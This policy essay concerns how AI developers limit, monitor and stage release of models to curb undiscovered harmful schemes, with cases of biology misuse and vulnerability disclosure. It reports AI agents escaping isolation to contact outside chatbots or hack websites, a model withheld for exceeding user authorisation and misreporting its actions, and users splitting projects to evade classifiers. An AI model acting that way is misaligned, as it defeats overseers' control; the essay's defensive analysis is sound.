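Finding an undiscovered scheme probably takes more work than asking about a known one, so limiting how much work an AI system does for a user can help where a topic filter can't. OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, but few users need anything on that scale.

Suppose an agent searching for a scheme has a one in 100,000 chance of finding one each day (an invented figure). Over ten days, ten thousand agents would have a 63 per cent chance of success, while one agent would have a chance of one in 10,000. An attacker with a hundred accounts could raise that to 1 per cent, so a limit on agents per account works best when the developer also checks that each account belongs to a different person. The calculation treats each day's work as a separate attempt, but an agent that can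 build on what it learned the day before may do much better, which is another reason to limit how long a single project can run.

Long projects also create problems that short tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks. Its persistence gave it more chances to take unwanted actions, and in limited internal use it failed in new ways that existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests.

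The developer can apply such limits quickly and lift them one job at a time. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from doing work that could run code or use tools capable of reaching the internet. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company later restored a more limited way to run code and assessed each kind of work before allowing it to resume. A customer can usually work around a model that refuses one question in a hundred, but loses the whole job if a three-day simulation stops after an hour, so the developer should offer longer runs to verified users. A time limit also doesn't prevent someone from finding a scheme in a single conversation.

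### Access for defenders first

In April 2026 Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the company feared the model would make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year. Anthropic gave it to eleven outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free use and said it did not plan to release the model generally (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). It planned to try new safeguards first on a less dangerous Opus model.

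Anthropic was worried about hacking but restricted the whole model, so the restriction covered unlisted schemes in every field. It also kept the model from chemists and doctors who had no interest in hacking. Anthropic later restricted access by topic instead. According to mythos.one, the company describes Fable 5.1, which anyone can use, and Mythos 5.1, which only vetted organizations can use, as the same model with different safeguards. The public therefore has the model's general research ability, and vetted users get extra access in areas listed as dangerous. In October Anthropic also divided its programme for security professionals into three levels of access, so that a team can apply for the level its work needs.

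OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-6 Cyber in November 2026. CNA reports that the model went first to selected customers of Daybreak Red, OpenAI's programme for authorised security work, and that all approved customers would get it over the following weeks. On the same day, OpenAI gave all approved customers the older, weaker GPT-5.6 Cyber, so most could start work with that while a few tried the stronger model.

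The case for giving defenders a head start is that attackers will eventually have similar tools. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", a period when AI can give defenders an advantage that may not last. There is some evidence that vetted users make good use of it. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* cites a European review of 27 software projects that used several companies' models. The projects' maintainers assessed 88 possible flaws and confirmed 95 per cent of them. OpenAI is describing its own customers, but the maintainers who confirmed the flaws would have had to repair them.

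Giving trusted defenders access first works against unlisted software flaws because they can use the same model to find flaws and help fix them, even if nobody knew about those flaws in advance. A head start helps less against physical schemes because defences take so long to build. This is true even of defences that don't depend on the details of the scheme, such as ventilation that removes many kinds of germ from the air. For physical schemes, the main benefit of trusted access is that fewer people can use the model to search for them.

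OpenAI also offers vetted access in the life sciences through its Rosalind model. Such a programme lets legitimate biologists do work that a broad filter would block, but it does not make it harder for users of the ordinary model to find a scheme outside the topics the filter covers.

### What a staged release can teach

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* lists learning from gradual deployment as one of the company's principles. This approach works well for problems that happen often. For example, the failures of OpenAI's long-running model appeared while only a limited group of staff were using it.

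A small first stage provides much less evidence about rare discoveries. If a thousand users find no scheme, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3 per cent on the chance that a given user finds one. That bound would still allow 3,000 discoveries among a million users. The vetted users in the first stage are also less likely to be looking for ways to hurt people. A staged release limits how many people can find a scheme while the developer runs other tests, but an uneventful first month is weak evidence that it is safe to add a million users.

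### OpenAI's gates for research, internal use and public release

A developer can also apply restrictions before any customer has the model. In its account of 18 November 2026, OpenAI divides a model's life into three stages (research, employee use and public release) and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, describes what happens at each stage.

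During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. It trains its frontier models without live internet access, inside several layers of barriers, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. It gives three reasons for being strict at this stage: the models have not finished their safety training, researchers sometimes run them at a much larger scale than customers do, and training involves huge numbers of actions that nobody checks individually.

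When employees start using a model for ordinary work, the model can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. OpenAI then relies less on isolation and more on the model's own behaviour, classifiers and monitoring. Before this stage, OpenAI tests, among other things, whether the model tries to get round security limits. It also adds the same classifiers against cyberattacks and biological weapons that will apply to public users.

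Before public release, OpenAI runs more safety tests and reviews the alerts from internal use. Outside organizations also test its most capable models. After release, OpenAI investigates suspicious accounts, which can reveal a pattern that no single conversation shows.

Isolation covers unlisted schemes well, because a model with no internet connection can't send out anything on any subject. That protection weakens at each gate as the model gains users and tools, and the classifiers that partly replace it are designed for known kinds of misuse. OpenAI could close some of this gap by requiring an open-ended search for unlisted schemes before the model passes each gate. A good time to search would be when employees are using the model, since they can try it on real problems while OpenAI still monitors every use.

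Gates are useful only if the developer can also send a model back. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a system that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. Each research job that uses AI agents needs an approved safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that the work is safe enough. If Control Room fails, it refuses every request.

A fast off switch doesn't speed up the decision to use it. On 20 September, before OpenAI introduced Control Room, an agent in training found a gap in its isolation and sent a question to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. Someone should have the authority to stop a job first and investigate afterwards, because a false alarm that pauses one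 job for a morning does little harm.

### Withholding a model and pausing training

OpenAI used both of the strongest restrictions in September 2026. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October while it investigated the chatbot incident and added two independent barriers. Late in September it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, says in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised and for telling them what it had done. She adds that there is a trade-off, because a model that stops at every obstacle will seem lazy.

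Those reasons concern how the model behaves rather than which subjects it knows, so a developer can apply the same standard without first listing any schemes. Users had to wait about seven weeks, until OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Withholding a model for years would be a far greater loss to them, and rivals might release something similar in the meantime.

Pausing training prevents new abilities from developing, but it doesn't stop people from finding a scheme with models they already have. A developer concerned about a released model needs to restrict that model, even if it has paused work on the next one.

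### Combining restrictions

Developers usually combine several restrictions so that one can catch what another misses. In an invented example, refusals, classifiers and identity checks each miss 10 per cent of attempts and fail independently, so one attempt in a thousand gets past all three. For a scheme the developer has not listed, the refusals and classifiers might each miss 90 per cent of attempts while the identity checks still miss 10 per cent, so about 8 per cent of attempts would succeed. Without the identity checks, 81 per cent would succeed, or 90 per cent if the developer had trained the refusals and classifiers on the same list and they always failed together.

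Another topic filter would therefore help much less than a restriction that doesn't depend on the topic. For a model with much better research ability, the developer could begin with narrow filters for listed dangers and a limit on large projects for everyone except verified users, instead of restricting the model to vetted users from the start. Most people would hardly notice the limit, and the developer could lift it within hours. If an open-ended search then turned up several near misses, the developer could restrict the whole model to vetted users while it investigated.

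If a restriction is easy to lift, the developer might lift it for the wrong reason, such as a rival's launch or complaints from a large customer. When the developer imposes the restriction, it should write down which test results would justify loosening it. It should require the same evidence whether it loosens the restriction all at once or in small steps.

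## Watching use after release and adjusting the restrictions

A developer chooses its restrictions by guessing what people will try to do with a system. After release, the developer can compare those guesses with actual use if it keeps records and someone reviews them.

### How monitoring works

Monitoring usually begins with an automatic flag. In a plan from October 2024, Anthropic described classifiers that check requests and answers in real time. Slower checks run afterwards, when no user is waiting. In these, a small, cheap model scans the conversations and passes anything suspicious to a stronger one, and people review the cases that need judgement. Anthropic planned to update its classifiers using what the later stages caught.

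A single conversation often reveals little, so investigators also group sessions that seem to belong to the same person or project. An expert then assesses those sessions together. The developer can limit the accounts, ban them, or alert other companies and the authorities. It should also revise its threat models, because a filter retrained on one case may miss a similar plan on a different subject.

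Monitoring can also reveal another danger for the developer to guard against. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes people who used Claude to write software for rockets and armed drones. The company has since introduced classifiers for weapons development and powerful explosives.

By January 2027 Anthropic hopes to have a system that can investigate misuse with little or no human help. It will start with possible cyberattacks on some of its products.

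### Signs that don't depend on the topic

Flags based on a list of topics will mostly miss schemes that aren't on the list, but people with something to hide may behave oddly whatever the subject. They may conceal who or where they are, spread one project over many sessions, or return under a new name after a ban.

In one of the weapons cases, engineers in northern Yemen used Claude to develop guidance software for rockets. They hid the software's purpose and divided the work so that no single session revealed it. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of their requests, but not all. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, before Anthropic banned its accounts. In another case, a buyer in Moscow asked for help with price enquiries and tender documents. Each request looked routine, but together they showed that the buyer was trying to evade export controls.

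Plenty of innocent people show the same signs. Suppose that 10 of a system's 10 million users are looking for a way to cause mass harm. Of those ten, 60 per cent hide their identity, 50 per cent split up their project, and 40 per cent keep pursuing the same goal after repeated refusals. Among everyone else, the shares are 5 per cent, 1 per cent and 0.5 per cent. If the signs are independent, these invented figures give the following results:

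| Signs required for a review | Dangerous users flagged | Innocent users flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden identity | 6 | 500,000 |
| Hidden identity and a split project | 3 | 5,000 |
| Both of these, and persistence after refusals | About 1 | 25 |

Experts could review 26 accounts in a few days, but they would miss almost nine of the ten dangerous users. If the developer required only two signs, it would flag three of the ten along with 5,000 innocent accounts, and a strong model could sort through the flagged accounts before any person read them. In practice the signs are probably correlated. Someone who hides their identity for privacy may also use several accounts, so the developer would flag more innocent users than estimated here.

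None of these signs would reveal a curious student who registered honestly and came across a scheme by accident.

### Five biology cases

In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons. To its knowledge, no company had published such evidence from its own platform before. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm.

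One case began in May, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to alter the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus in ways that would affect how it spreads and evades the immune system. Such research can lead to better vaccines or to a more dangerous virus. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute, so Anthropic investigated further. It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists hidden access to Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer it.

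Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks behind them, and told governments and the other AI companies affected. The platform's operator regained access within days. The research also continued, and Claude helped edit documents about it.

Another researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers block such work on its stronger models, so the researcher used two weaker ones. The company estimates that these models gave limited, mostly clerical help. In a separate case, someone spent about an hour using the much stronger Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The classifiers didn't block it because the research focused on weakening a virus. But knowing which genes help a virus evade the immune system is equally useful to someone who wants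 to preserve or strengthen that ability.

The other two cases involved venoms and toxins. One researcher built a system for designing molecules based on animal venoms. The stated aim was to find painkillers and other medicines, but the system could also have produced paralysing agents. The other researcher redesigned toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports. The researcher might have been hiding weapons work, or just keeping unpublished research confidential.

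The classifier hardly interfered with either project. Anthropic had built it to keep novices away from known weapons, and these users were experts working on new compounds. The company banned their accounts for using Claude from unsupported regions, which it could establish without deciding whether anyone meant harm.

Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, who calls judging such cases "an incredibly nuanced situation". According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, the company withheld the names of the scientists, their institutions and their countries, partly because it was unsure of their aims. That was fair to the scientists, but it means outsiders can't check Anthropic's account.

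Anthropic concludes that classifiers alone can't separate good from bad uses of advanced biology, and that developers also need to verify users and keep enough data to detect misuse. The cases support this, because investigators had to rely on information about the accounts and institutions when the classifiers let the work through.

The cases are less informative about the people most likely to use a cheap destructive scheme. In all five, the scientists appear to have had institutional or state backing, and they had broken Anthropic's regional rules, which gave investigators something to look for. An amateur working at home in a supported country would not have broken those rules. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science, but this kind of search can't find a small group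 with no institutional ties.

### Eleven months without biological classifiers

Monitoring can also fail because a setting has turned it off. Anthropic's biological classifiers missed about 133 million exchanges with contractors because of a setting intended only for internal use. The Next Web reports that the setting switched off both blocking and logging. Reviewers therefore received no flags, and nobody could find the dangerous conversations later without going back to the raw transcripts.

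About 50,000 people had this access, and most could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many of those vendors could not have screened out even an attacker with basic technical skills. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 such an attacker could probably have got a job with one of these vendors.

Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors had written and flag harmful biological content. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red teaming. People checked the remaining 62 by hand and found no misuse that gave an attacker practical help, according to *AI AgentSecurity & Supply Chain* (2026).

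This is fairly good evidence that nobody used the gap to get help with a known weapon, but weaker evidence about unlisted schemes, because Sonnet 5 screened for biological content that it could recognise as harmful.

The gap also led Anthropic to revise its February assessment, which had left out the contractor traffic. In August the company retroactively raised its estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons because it had been wrong about how much of its models' use its safeguards covered. The new rating was still no higher than "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

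Thezvi thinks Anthropic is right to worry most about other gaps of the same kind. He points to an evaluation in which models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review old records. In another incident, a few contractors obtained a key that gave them unrestricted access to Mythos Preview. Thezvi expects many people who claim to have beaten a classifier to have found a route that avoids it altogether.

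Counting flags each week might have exposed the contractor gap much sooner. The 1,197 transcripts average about 25 a week, so a week with no flags should have looked strange, even if staff and red teamers produced most of them in bursts. A developer can also send a harmless test request through every route each day and check that a flag reaches a reviewer. At the average rate, a gap caught within a day would have covered about 400,000 exchanges instead of 133 million.

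### Automated red teaming and bug bounties

Even a classifier that checks every conversation can miss things, so developers run bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find ways past it. Anthropic's has had hundreds of participants, and the company set a goal of building, by January 2027, a red-teaming method that outperforms all of them combined.

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met the goal early. It had compared an automated system with the bounties it ran on its biological classifiers between April and September, using eight questions and three generations of classifiers, for a total of 24 pairs. The system beat the best human submission in 23 pairs and matched it in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties had taken weeks or months.

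Anthropic ran and judged the comparison itself and has not yet published the details. The 24 results also come from only eight questions, so they are not fully independent. Still, such a one-sided result is hard to explain by chance. If the result holds, a developer can retest its classifiers after every change instead of waiting months for outsiders to test them.

Attackers may eventually have similar tools, which could make an unchanged classifier easier to beat. In August thezvi noted that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, seemed much better at getting past Anthropic's classifiers than the company's other sources of testing. A developer should therefore keep paying outsiders to try to beat its classifiers. Neither kind of test covers unlisted schemes, though.

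### Setting the triggers in advance

A developer can plan how to respond to different monitoring findings even though it can't predict what it will find. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) contrasts "predict-then-act" planning, which ranks threats and prepares for the worst of them, with "monitor-and-adapt" planning, in which people agree in advance on signposts, watch for them, and revise the plan when one appears. Dutch flood planners use the second method. It suits the risk from cheap destructive schemes because the developer doesn't have to know which scheme will turn up.

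A signpost is useful only if someone has to act on it. The following invented table gives each signal a response, a person and a deadline:

| Signal | Change | Who acts, and by when |
|---|---|---|
| A daily test request produces no flag | Users on that route get a weaker model until monitoring works | Engineer on duty, within 1 hour |
| One account shows three signs of concealment | The account can't run long projects until an expert reviews it | Investigator on duty, within 24 hours |
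| Two reviewers agree that a user is one obstacle away from a cheap destructive scheme | Only verified users can run long projects in that field | Head of safety, within 4 hours |
| Refusals of hazardous requests fall by 5 percentage points in a repeated test such as BioTIER | The previous filter settings return | Head of safeguards, within 2 days |
| A filter blocks over 2 per cent of legitimate conversations in a field, and two rounds of red teaming find no new way past a narrower one | The narrower filter replaces it | Heads of safety and product together, within 30 days |
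| Reviewers confirm no serious case for 90 days, and a new open-ended search finds no near misses | The time limit on projects rises from 24 to 48 hours | Heads of safety and product together, within 30 days |

If a test request fails, the engineer follows the response already set out in the table, without having to work out whether anyone has misused the route. A false alarm gives some users a weaker model for a few hours. The deadlines for tightening are short because people can do a lot quickly with a strong model. The orthopoxvirus application took about an hour, so a weekly review would have come too late to affect it.

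Relaxing a restriction takes longer and needs more evidence than tightening one, because monitoring may have missed something during a quiet period. Suppose monitoring catches 30 per cent of serious attempts and two people each make one during the 90 days. The chance that it catches neither is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 per cent. The table therefore also requires a new search before the limit rises.

If tightening is always easier than relaxing, though, restrictions will pile up. The developer can prevent this by requiring the head of safety to review every emergency restriction after two weeks and either lift it or give written reasons for keeping it. Two of the triggers in the table also require a decision within 30 days on whether to relax a restriction, so a manager can't keep one by ignoring the evidence against it.

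A more serious problem is that companies may rewrite the triggers when they become inconvenient. Thezvi expects a company to change a threshold, or find some other way to ignore it, if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He also expects companies to act on an obvious danger that falls below a threshold. He would rather they respected the threshold even when they think a case shouldn't count. A developer could apply changes to its table only to later events, so that nobody can raise the 2 per cent limit while deciding whether a filter has exceeded it.

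### Preparing responses that serve many threats

Triggers are of little use if the people they name can't do what the table requires. An influenza pandemic topped the UK's register of national risks from 2008 to 2020, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that the country had not prepared for a disease that people could spread without symptoms. They propose that governments test which response capabilities would help across a wide range of AI crises, instead of preparing mainly for the most likely one.

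They define a capability as something a government can do to a particular target, such as containing an AI system already in use. They start with four kinds of crisis: biological attacks, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and concentration of power. For each kind, they choose three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intended the harm, and look for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. This makes the scenarios varied, even if some are unlikely. Too little variety can skew the list of capabilities that planners draw from the scenarios, as happened with an older American set in which 12 of the 15 scenarios involved terrorism.

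Raters then judge whether each capability would help in each scenario, whether the government could use it in time without special preparation, and whether anything could replace it. In a pilot, the team rated 13 of 65 capabilities. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every way of setting priorities. However, the team judged that mobilising institutions could stop a crisis outright in only 4 per cent of scenarios, compared with 32 per cent for containing a system in use, so a government would need both. The team also judged that 12 of the 13 generally need preparation before a crisis.

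These results are tentative. The researchers made the ratings themselves, with no more than two for each capability, and they describe the numbers as illustrative. Their method doesn't specify when a government should act, which they call "a deliberate non-goal, and a real limit". Their practical advice, which doesn't depend on the exact rankings, is that governments should decide now which institution would lead in each kind of crisis and check whether officials already have working relationships with AI companies.

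Developers could prepare in the same way. Whatever the scheme, they may need to search recent conversations for a new pattern, switch off one capability without closing the whole service, or consult a toxicologist that evening. They should practise these tasks, because a drill may reveal problems such as the only engineer who can change the filter being unavailable.

### Privacy and false accusation

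People tell AI systems about their illnesses, legal troubles and unpublished research. Searching for unlisted schemes intrudes on users more than a topic filter does, because the developer doesn't know which conversations will matter and has to keep more of them. Scientists in the biology cases also revealed secrets that Anthropic considers useful for defence. Anthropic expects AI companies to see things that governments can't, which many users will find alarming, particularly when a company shares what it learns with governments.

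The main reply is that a developer can't investigate conversations it has deleted. Anthropic could check what its contractors had done only because it still had the transcripts. If it had deleted everything after 30 days, it could have examined transcripts from only about one of the eleven months. In May 2026 Anthropic said that, for safety reasons, it was working on better data retention for certain future models.

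A developer that keeps conversations can still limit who reads them. It can let staff see a conversation only after a model has flagged it, record who opens it, and set a date for deleting it. It can also study groups of similar conversations instead of individual ones. When Anthropic let outside researchers study such groups, its staff first checked every group for threats to privacy or safety. These measures reduce the intrusion, but users still have to trust the developer to follow them.

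Monitoring can also lead to false accusations. A scientist wrongly suspected of making weapons may lose access in the middle of a project, and in some countries a rumour could put them in danger. In the example with three signs, banning everyone flagged would punish 25 innocent people for each dangerous one.

Figures on wrongful bans are hard to interpret. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals from banned users and reversed about 1,700 bans, roughly 3 per cent of the appeals. These figures cover bans for any reason. The company also judged the appeals itself, and some people with a good case probably never appealed, so the true share of wrongful bans could be higher or lower.

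A developer can reduce the harm to innocent users by starting with a temporary limit. For example, it can stop an account from running long projects until the user verifies their identity and explains the work. Most innocent researchers could then carry on after a short delay. If the developer still decides on a ban, someone who wasn't involved in the original decision should hear any appeal. The developer should tell the user which rule they broke, and shouldn't call anyone a weapons maker based only on a hidden address and an unusual project.

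## What to do when a new scheme is found

A developer might learn of a new cheap destructive scheme from its own search, from monitoring, or from a stranger's email. It then has to confirm that the scheme would work, limit who knows about it, tell the people who can defend against it, restrict the model, and decide what to publish and when. These steps should overlap. A reversible limit on the model takes only hours to impose, so the developer should impose one while specialists check the scheme, and lift it if they find that the scheme wouldn't work.

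The developer can confirm a scheme well enough to act without demonstrating it. Two or three specialists can separately compare each step with published results and test a doubtful step with harmless materials. Nobody should make any dangerous part, because someone could steal it and the people who made it would have learned how to do so. If the specialists agree on every step but one, the developer should act as though the scheme works.

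The developer should keep a list of everyone who knows about the scheme, starting in the first hour. If each person has a 2 per cent chance per year of leaking it (an invented figure), the yearly chance of a leak is about 10 per cent with five people and 64 per cent with fifty. Conversations in which the model described the scheme need the same protection, since there may be copies in logs, backups and reviewers' queues.

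### What can give a scheme away

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) distinguishes several kinds of information hazard. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable person can develop alone, such as the idea that fission could power a bomb. An attention hazard comes from pointing out an especially potent option, even a published one, because people who want to do harm have countless options and don't know which is best.

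The idea is often the most dangerous part of a cheap scheme, since the materials and skills are easy to get. Encryption and locked rooms mostly protect data, but an employee may give away the scheme just by mentioning at dinner which household product has worried the safety team.

Bostrom also warns that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire, because people infer that the secret must be valuable. In the 1980s the British government tried to ban *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a former intelligence officer, and it became a bestseller. A restriction on an AI model can attract attention in the same way, for example if a model that answers every other question about cleaning products suddenly refuses one.

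The developer should therefore restrict a wider area than the scheme requires, such as all long projects in a field, and make the change at the same time as others. This blocks more legitimate work, and the developer can't fully explain the restriction. But the engineers who train and test a narrow filter would also need examples of the scheme.

### When one person can decide for everyone

Anyone who knows about a scheme can publish it, and some may sincerely believe they should. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that harmful publication can be likely even if everyone has good intentions. Suppose *N* people independently estimate the value of publishing, and each publishes if their estimate is positive. If publishing would do harm, and each person has a chance *p* of wrongly thinking it would do good, the chance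 that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. In their example, the harm is as large as a typical error in the estimates, which makes *p* about 16 per cent. The chance of publication is then about 50 per cent with four people and 82 per cent with ten.

In the late 1970s, staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out how a hydrogen bomb operates and published it because they believed secrecy kept the public out of nuclear policy. The four governments thought to know the mechanism had each chosen to keep it secret, but one magazine's decision to publish was enough to make it public. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether the magazine was wrong.

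"The Unilateralist's Curse" proposes a principle of conformity: people who could each act alone should become less willing to do so, until the group as a whole no longer acts too often. If they can talk safely, they should share their reasons and decide together. Otherwise, each should demand a larger expected benefit before acting. In one version of the model, where the true value of publishing is as likely to be good as bad, each of four people should publish only if their estimate of the benefit exceeds the size of a typical error.

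Requiring everyone's agreement creates the opposite problem, because one mistaken objection can block a justified warning. If five managers must all approve a warning to the people who could defend against a scheme, and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of wrongly objecting, a justified warning will be blocked 67 per cent of the time. A majority vote would block it about 6 per cent of the time. A developer should settle the voting rule before anyone finds a scheme.

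The model assumes that everyone wants the common good. But a developer also wants to sell its product, so an employee who suspects it of concealing a scheme in order to protect a launch has a good reason not to defer to colleagues. The developer can name an outside body that any employee may report to, such as a government institute with secure facilities. The employee can then challenge the company without making public how the scheme works.

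### Software flaws and shorter deadlines

People who find software flaws have long used coordinated disclosure. They tell the software's maintainers privately, then publish after a deadline or once a repair, called a patch, is ready. Anthropic is shortening its deadlines for flaws that it reports from 1 January 2027. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* compares the old and new rules:

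| Situation | Until the end of 2026 | From January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical or high-severity flaw | 90 days | 30 days |
| Other flaw | 90 days | 45 days |
| Flaw that attackers already use | 7 days | 7 days |
| Maintainer doesn't reply, so Anthropic contacts an outside coordinator | After 30 days | After 15 days |
| Wait between a patch and full technical details | 45 days | 30 days |

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows 14 more days if a maintainer is making progress and asks for them. The company will agree on a timeline with the vendor for flaws that affect critical infrastructure or require a change to an internet standard.

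Anthropic gives two reasons for the change: AI speeds up repairs, and other models increasingly rediscover the same flaws. Some independent evidence supports the second reason. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Bagnall (2026), who helps develop the file-sharing program Samba, estimates that "maybe a third" of its valid security bugs are reported more than once, though this is a rough figure from one project. Another participant in the same discussion described independent groups reporting the same flaw while it was still secret. This supports the view that developers should treat any flaw an AI finds as already public.

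The evidence on repairs is less encouraging. Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects by 2 November, and knew of patches for 629, or about 12 per cent. Some of the others may have been reported too recently to be patched. But Anthropic holds serious reports that are more than 90 days old and still unpublished, and it is giving those maintainers 30 more days. If many maintainers can't meet the old deadline, publishing at the new one will sometimes reveal flaws to attackers before anyone has fixed them. On the other hand, users who know about a flaw can switch off the affected feature, and a deadline prevents a company from ignoring a report forever.

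Too much secrecy can also slow repairs. Anthropic at first required partners testing Mythos Preview to keep their findings inside the programme. In May it let them share findings with regulators, maintainers and the public, subject to responsible disclosure (Quartz, 2026). Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* reports that members of the US Congress had worried that such limits could hinder wider defence.

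A 30-day disclosure deadline would be a poor rule for a physical scheme, because no maintainer could release a patch if a developer published a way to poison a city's air.

### Repairing DNA screening before publication

In late 2023 Microsoft researchers began to test whether AI tools for designing proteins could defeat the software that DNA sellers use to screen orders. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) used openly available software to redesign proteins of concern, then ran the results through the screening tools. They didn't make the proteins.

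The screening tools could not reliably detect the redesigned versions. WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* reports more than 75,000 designs. The researchers and the tools' makers then developed patches that greatly improved detection of the designs most likely to work, though a small fraction still got through.

Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* describes how the team decided whom to tell before there was a patch. They considered anyone with the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours close enough to the problem to include. That test makes sense for a specialised experiment, but it would be a bad one for a cheap scheme, because a great many people have the tools and lack only the idea.

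Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* says the team worked with its partners in confidence for ten months and published only after DNA companies had widely adopted the patches. The paper came out in October 2025, about two years after the project began. Some of the governments, biosecurity organisations and policy experts the team consulted wanted full transparency so that others could check and extend the work, and some wanted restraint.

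The team published the main findings and put the sensitive data and code behind controlled access. Researchers apply to IBBIS, a biosecurity non-profit, and state who they are and what they intend to do. A committee of experts reviews each request, and the rules vary with how dangerous the material is. Approved users sign an agreement that includes confidentiality terms. IBBIS can release material once it is no longer dangerous, and another organisation will take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for this, which matters because the material may need protection for longer than a research grant lasts.

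The patches seem to have held up. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) gave four patched tools a harder test. Two performed well without further changes, and the other two improved after updates. But the team expects better design software to defeat this kind of screening eventually, and says tools that predict what an unfamiliar sequence does are not yet ready for use. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre likewise calls predicting new proteins of concern a significant future challenge. The patched tools therefore cover disguised versions of listed dangers much better than unlisted dangers.

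The study is the best model for a developer that finds a scheme, but its circumstances were favourable. A few companies ran the defence that had the gap, and they could fix it with software and had strong reasons to cooperate.

### The public warning about mirror life

Many biological molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life on Earth builds its proteins and DNA from only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Supporters of the idea once expected such organisms to be safely isolated from other life. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* says these supporters missed the danger of something that replicates by itself and doesn't degrade.

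In December 2024 a group of scientists warned in *Science* that immune systems might not work against mirror bacteria and that natural predators might not eat them. They thought someone might be able to create mirror bacteria in 10 to 30 years, and argued that nobody should unless new data dispelled the concerns. *Mirror life at the crossroads*, which recounts the warning, came out of symposia in Japan where researchers discussed how to regulate the work.

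The warning led to much discussion. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards* lists an expert meeting convened by the UK government in January 2025 and conferences in Paris and Manchester later that year. Germany's biological safety commission endorsed the scientists' recommendations in September 2025, and a UNESCO bioethics committee raised the risks too. Participants at the UK meeting identified a need for new ways to screen for mirror life. The paper, from October 2026, is about one such method.

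The notes of the UK meeting also say that people won't understand many of the risks "unless it comes into being". Nobody can fully confirm the danger of mirror life without building it, so scientists have to make decisions with incomplete evidence. *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, by two founding members of a US biosecurity advisory board, proposes questions to answer before a dangerous experiment, such as whether it addresses a problem that humanity needs to solve to protect itself from a significant threat. *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria* (2026) gives more weight to possible benefits and criticizes the debate for focusing mostly on dangers.

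The public warning was reasonable because an attacker could not have used it soon, and because the researchers and funders who needed to hold back worked in too many countries for a private message to reach them all. But most of what has followed has been meetings and recommendations, and nobody will know whether restraint works until a laboratory comes close to making such an organism.

Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, finds that bans tend to work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one authority can make and enforce the decision. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight. Mirror life currently requires advanced laboratories, so restraint could work. Publicly asking people not to use a cheap destructive scheme would mainly reveal it to those who would ignore the request.

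### When secrecy helps

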